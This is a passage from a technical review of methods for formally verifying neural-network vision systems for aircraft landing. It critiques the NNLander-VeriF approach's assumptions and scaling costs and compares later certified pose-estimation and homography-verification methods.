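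The widening also has a problem with units. Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive β and γ from the distance between two aircraft states, in metres and radians, but apply them to distances in pixels. They assume that a δ-FC motion model is still δ-FC in image coordinates. That is reasonable for a bounded area short of the runway, but β and γ will be different functions in image coordinates. For the aircraft in the example, a command difference of 1.1 changes the pitch by 0.11 radians in one step. On a 40 mm sensor, that moves the far end of the runway by about 13 pixels in ζ₄, but the widening allows only 8. So the formula gives far too many arrows in ζ₁ but could miss some in ζ₄, and a missing arrow would invalidate Proposition 3.

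The regions are also coarse. On a 40 mm sensor, the regions with ζ₁ between 4 and 5 cover distances from 800 to 1,067 metres. The aircraft needs about 107 steps to cross that range, about five times as many as the check covers. The near end of the runway leaves the image at 400 metres, so the grid doesn't cover the last part of the approach, where the aircraft has the least room to recover from a mistake.

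The choice of coordinates is strange. On the centreline, ζ₁ gives the distance and ζ₂ the altitude, so the pitch has to come from ζ₃. But ζ₃ depends only on the cosine of the pitch, which is the same whether the nose is up or down by a given angle. If the aircraft in the example pitches up or down by 0.01 radians, ζ₃ is the same in both cases, while ζ₄ differs by 2.4 pixels.

Many of the region centres would not correspond to any aircraft position either. The example aircraft is in the region whose centre has ζ₁ = 4.5 and ζ₃ = 7.5. On a 40 mm sensor, those values put the near end of the runway 914 metres away and the far end 6,400 metres away, so the runway would have to be about 5,500 metres long. The real runway is 3,000 metres long, so h has no inverse there and the method cannot draw the arrows from that region. If the third coordinate is ζ₄ instead, the centre corresponds to an aircraft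 914 metres out, 37 metres up and almost exactly level. The printed ζ₃ may well be a misprint for ζ₄. If it is not, the verifier still needs ranges for ζ₄ and ζ₅, which the augmented network takes as inputs, and the paper does not give them.

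## How far the result carries: image size, assumptions and later methods

The experiment used 256-pixel images of a scene that was empty except for two lines, in still air. A practical landing camera has far more pixels and captures much more than two lines.

### The cost of larger images

The figures in this subsection's table are calculated from the 2022 paper's formulas and timings, but the paper does not report them. They start from the 3.6 days (86 hours) calculated earlier for 16 × 16 images. Doubling the side of the image while keeping regions the same size in pixels gives 8 times as many regions, because the grid has three dimensions, and 4 times as many neurons in the perception network. The table assumes that the time per region grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which is optimistic for a verifier that may have to try many combinations of neuron settings.

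| Image | Perception neurons per runway line | Regions | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 17,408 | 4,096 | 86 hours |
| 32 × 32 | 69,632 | 32,768 | 115 days |
| 64 × 64 | 278,528 | 262,144 | 10 years |
| 640 × 480 | 20.9 million | 197 million | 570,000 years |

Each region can be checked separately, so 115 machines could finish the 32 × 32 check in a day, but no realistic number of machines would be enough for the last row.

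The graph grows as well. At twice the resolution, the same difference in commands moves the runway by twice as many pixels, so a region may need arrows to 8 times as many other regions. With 8 times as many regions, the graph could have 64 times as many arrows.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the number of pixels directly affects how well the method scales, and they call for more compact graphs. The method could probably use much less computation. Regions don't have to shrink along with the pixels, because only the variation in commands inside each region matters. Most of the perception network is also irrelevant to any single region. A straight line crosses at most 1,119 pixels of a 640 × 480 image, under 0.4% of the total, and it cannot move far within a small region. A verifier could therefore delete the neurons for every pixel that stays blank throughout the region.

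For this reason, the number of neurons doesn't reliably show whether a verifier can handle a network. The largest network in PeregriNN's published tests had 1,536 neurons. In 2023, Santa Cruz and Shoukry computed bounds on a perception network for 640 × 480 images in about 20 minutes per region, using an ordinary laptop processor. Their problem was easier because they needed only a range for each pixel and the network had no controller attached. Estornell and colleagues included controllers and passed bounds on 30,000 colour values through networks with six layers. Both methods calculate bounds that may be loose, whereas PeregriNN searches for a definite answer. Verifiers can therefore handle large networks if loose bounds are enough to prove the property.

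Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff write in *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) that verification has advanced rapidly but still concentrates on local robustness, which means showing that small changes to an input cannot change the output too much. NNLander-VeriF checks for this in each region, so it would benefit directly from better tools.

### What the proof takes for granted

The 2022 paper lists some of its simplifications as limitations or topics for future work. Others appear only as part of the model, so readers have to infer what they exclude.

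| Assumption | Example of what breaks it | Conceded in the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| The image shows only two straight lines | Painted markings, a taxiway, a curved edge | Yes |
| The image has no noise | Rain, glare, a faulty pixel | Yes |
| The camera model is exact | Lens distortion, a mount that has shifted | Yes |
| There is no wind | A gust or a steady crosswind | Yes |
| Every pixel is black or white, and the runway always stands out | Dusk, snow, worn paint | Only as general uncertainty about the environment |
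| The runway is flat and its size is known | A different airport, a sloping runway | No |
| Pitch is the only angle that changes | Banking or turning | No |
| Speed is constant | Slowing down before touchdown | No |
| Commands take effect exactly and at once | A delay in the controls | No |

Some of these assumptions would be fairly easy to remove. The runway's size, the aircraft's speed and the wind affect how the aircraft moves through image coordinates, but they do not affect the perception network, which can draw a line between any two points. A runway of a different length would need a new graph, but the verifier's results for the regions would still hold as long as that graph tolerated the same μ. Wind of limited strength could be modeled by widening the arrows further.

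Adding angles makes verification take longer. A full pose (position and orientation) has six numbers. Dividing the range of each into 16 parts gives 16.8 million regions, and checking them at 76 seconds each would take 40 years. This calculation and the two that follow are not in the paper.

The assumptions also depend on each other. An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second in a 5 metre-per-second crosswind has to point about 11.5 degrees into the wind to stay on the centreline. With the 40 mm sensor assumed in the earlier examples, the camera's field of view is less than 6 degrees wide, so the runway would leave the image. Adding wind to the motion model would not capture this unless the camera model also included sideways rotation.

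Calibration errors matter more in higher-resolution images. If the focal length is wrong by 1%, a point at the edge of an image 16 pixels wide moves by 0.08 pixels, which hardly matters. In an image 640 pixels wide, it moves by 3.2 pixels, enough to shift the runway edge into different pixels.

Noise and clutter are harder to include because they can change pixels independently of the aircraft's position. Each pixel that might change adds another input for the verifier, beyond the augmented network's five.

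### Certified position estimates

Shoukry and various co-authors have since addressed clutter, noise and the missing angles. However, their later papers certify estimates of where the camera is, and none proves that a landing is safe. Proving that would also require a controller, a motion model and a proof that the aircraft stays safe for every error the estimate might contain.

The runway filter that Santa Cruz and Shoukry published in 2023 removes objects other than the runway from the image. It divides the possible aircraft states into regions and uses bounds on the perception network to find which pixels the runway could light up from each region. For each region, the filter blanks all other pixels and tests whether the remaining pixels form a line at an angle and position that the region allows. The region that matches gives the aircraft's approximate position. A separate, unverified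 network also estimates the position. If its estimate falls outside the matching region, the system uses the region's centre instead.

The guarantee holds only under two conditions. First, nothing else in the scene may look like a runway, so the guarantee does not cover an airport with two parallel runways in view. Second, clutter must not touch the pixels where the runway could appear from the region that actually contains the aircraft, so the guarantee does not cover a vehicle parked across the runway's edge.

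They tested the filter on a tabletop runway 30 cm long and 20 cm wide, using an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. The camera took 1,320 images at 640 × 480 pixels. The 27 regions covered heights from 0.8 to 1 metre, distances from 1.6 to 1.8 metres and pitch angles from 0.5 to 0.7 radians. Preparing the regions took about 9 hours in total.

The paper gives the estimation error for only two images, 0.078 and 0.045, on a scale that combines metres and radians. These are weak evidence of accuracy, because the range of states is so narrow that always guessing its midpoint would give an average error of about 0.10 (this calculation is not in the paper). The clutter removal is more convincing, since a standard line detector found several false lines in one of the same images, but the paper shows only a couple of examples of this too.

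Santa Cruz and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to flat targets made of polygons, such as road signs and painted runway markings, and to all six numbers of the pose. Their camera model generates images from known poses, and they train a network to recover the pose from the image. They then test this network on a grid of poses and turn the worst result into a bound for every pose in the range:

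error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how quickly the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how quickly the estimate changes with the image.

Two of these values are questionable. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave identical images, but they explain that images from poses very close together must be identical. They set L₁ to 1, although black-and-white images have no such limit. The resulting figures are best read as estimates of the worst case.

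The tests used simulated 640 × 480 images of a slow-vehicle sign and of runway markings scaled down to 30 × 10 cm. The grids had about 1.6 million and 5.8 million poses. The last column below is calculated from the paper's pose ranges, using straight-line distance and the equivalent for angles.

| Target | Largest error on the grid | Certified bound | Largest error from always answering with the midpoint |
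|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, position | 375 mm | 434 mm | 816 mm |
| Sign, rotation | 16.0° | 21.8° | 45° |
| Runway markings, position | 1,963 mm | 2,033 mm | 1,637 mm |
| Runway markings, rotation | 24.5° | 31.5° | 20° |

The certified bound is useful for the sign, but for the runway markings it is worse than the guarantee available without using the image. The network is usually much more accurate than the bound suggests, with a median position error of 128 mm in a separate test, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

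Classical methods that match known points on the target to points in the image were often more accurate than the trained network. The best had a median position error of 23 mm on the runway markings, but it returned a usable answer for only 89% of poses, while the network always returned one. On the sign, the classical methods sometimes got the orientation wrong by more than 60 degrees, because the sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees.

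The later design also relaxes the 2023 conditions on noise and clutter. If at most n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L₂√n. For the runway markings, this adds about 22 mm when 1% of the pixels are wrong (a calculation not in the paper). A limited amount of clutter can also overlap the target, but the system may then return several candidate poses, and it guarantees only that one of them is close to the true pose. The clutter experiment again used 27 regions and 1,320 frames over the same range of positions as in 2023, and the paper shows results for 12 of them.

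Ladner and colleagues compute a set of poses that must contain the true one, without training an estimator. Before the flight, they divide the pose range into boxes and, for each box, compute every pixel the target could light up. When an image arrives, they discard the boxes that are inconsistent with it, then use the positions of the target's corners to shrink the remaining boxes. They can do this because they track how each corner's position depends on the pose, so a limit on where a corner appears also limits where the camera can be.

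The simulated landing used 200 × 200 images at distances of 50 to 350 metres, with 100 randomly drawn poses. For a painted "30", preparation took 1.9 hours and divided the range into 5,979 boxes. On average, 42 boxes remained after the first step, and the final set filled 0.16% of the original volume. The final set always contained the true pose.

That percentage refers to a volume with six dimensions, so if the set shrank equally in all of them, it would still cover about a third of each range, or roughly 100 metres of distance (this calculation is not in the paper). Accuracy improves close to the runway, where the markings look larger and small movements change the image more. Each image took an average of 2.8 seconds to process, during which the aircraft in the 2022 experiment would fly 70 metres. Ladner and colleagues used MATLAB and expect that a faster programming language and a graphics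 processor would reduce this time.

They also tested 138 real event-camera images of a road sign at 640 × 480, allowing up to 1% of the pixels to be wrong. The set again always contained the true pose. The set filled 5.5% of the volume for raw images and 1.2% after basic noise removal, with average times of 3.4 and 2.1 seconds. They chose the 1% limit from measurements, and the guarantee would not cover a noisier image. The method also assumes that noise never erases the target's edges and that the target is clearly visible, with no other objects in the image, but fog could violate both assumptions.

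### Moving objects and moving cameras

Estornell and colleagues include the controller in the analysis and follow the closed loop forward from a set of starting states. They divide the scene into objects, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it, and specify how each object moves in the image as the state changes. For a range of states, they compute upper and lower limits on every pixel's value. They pass these limits through the controller and the motion model to get a box that contains every possible next state, then repeat from that box.

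This avoids the grid over all possible states that is the main reason NNLander-VeriF scales so badly. The tests covered three simulated control exercises, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, computing the pixel limits took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for the cart and pole, and 26 for a two-part swinging arm. Images of 100 × 100 have 16 times as many pixels as images of 25 × 25, but the times rose by factors of only 12, 3.6 and 5.3.

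The boxes get wider with every step because each one includes some states that the system cannot reach. The published examples cover several steps, but a landing takes hundreds. The largest images also tended to give looser boxes, though the controllers' behaviour may be the cause, since each image size had its own controller.

The objects in these exercises rotate and slide across a flat picture. A runway also changes shape in the camera image as an aircraft approaches, because its near end grows faster than its far end. A homography is the mathematical rule for this kind of change. It converts a picture of a flat surface from one camera position into the picture from another.

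In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), Durand, Kouvaros and colleagues derive a formula for each pixel's value as the camera moves in three dimensions. They then calculate a limit on how quickly that value can change, and use the limit to enclose the value between two linear functions of the camera's pose, which a network verifier can use directly. Their method was up to 89% faster than the most recent earlier method and gave bounds up to 7% tighter.

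This removes several of NNLander-VeriF's restrictions. The camera can move and turn in three dimensions, and the image does not have to consist of two lines. The surface still has to be mostly flat, a requirement that fits a runway better than the buildings and trees around it.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, and found them systematically vulnerable to camera movement. They also describe their landing case study as the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under three-dimensional perturbations. The network in that study is a runway classifier and does not steer the aircraft, so the result covers whether the image label stays correct when the camera moves, but not the flight that follows.
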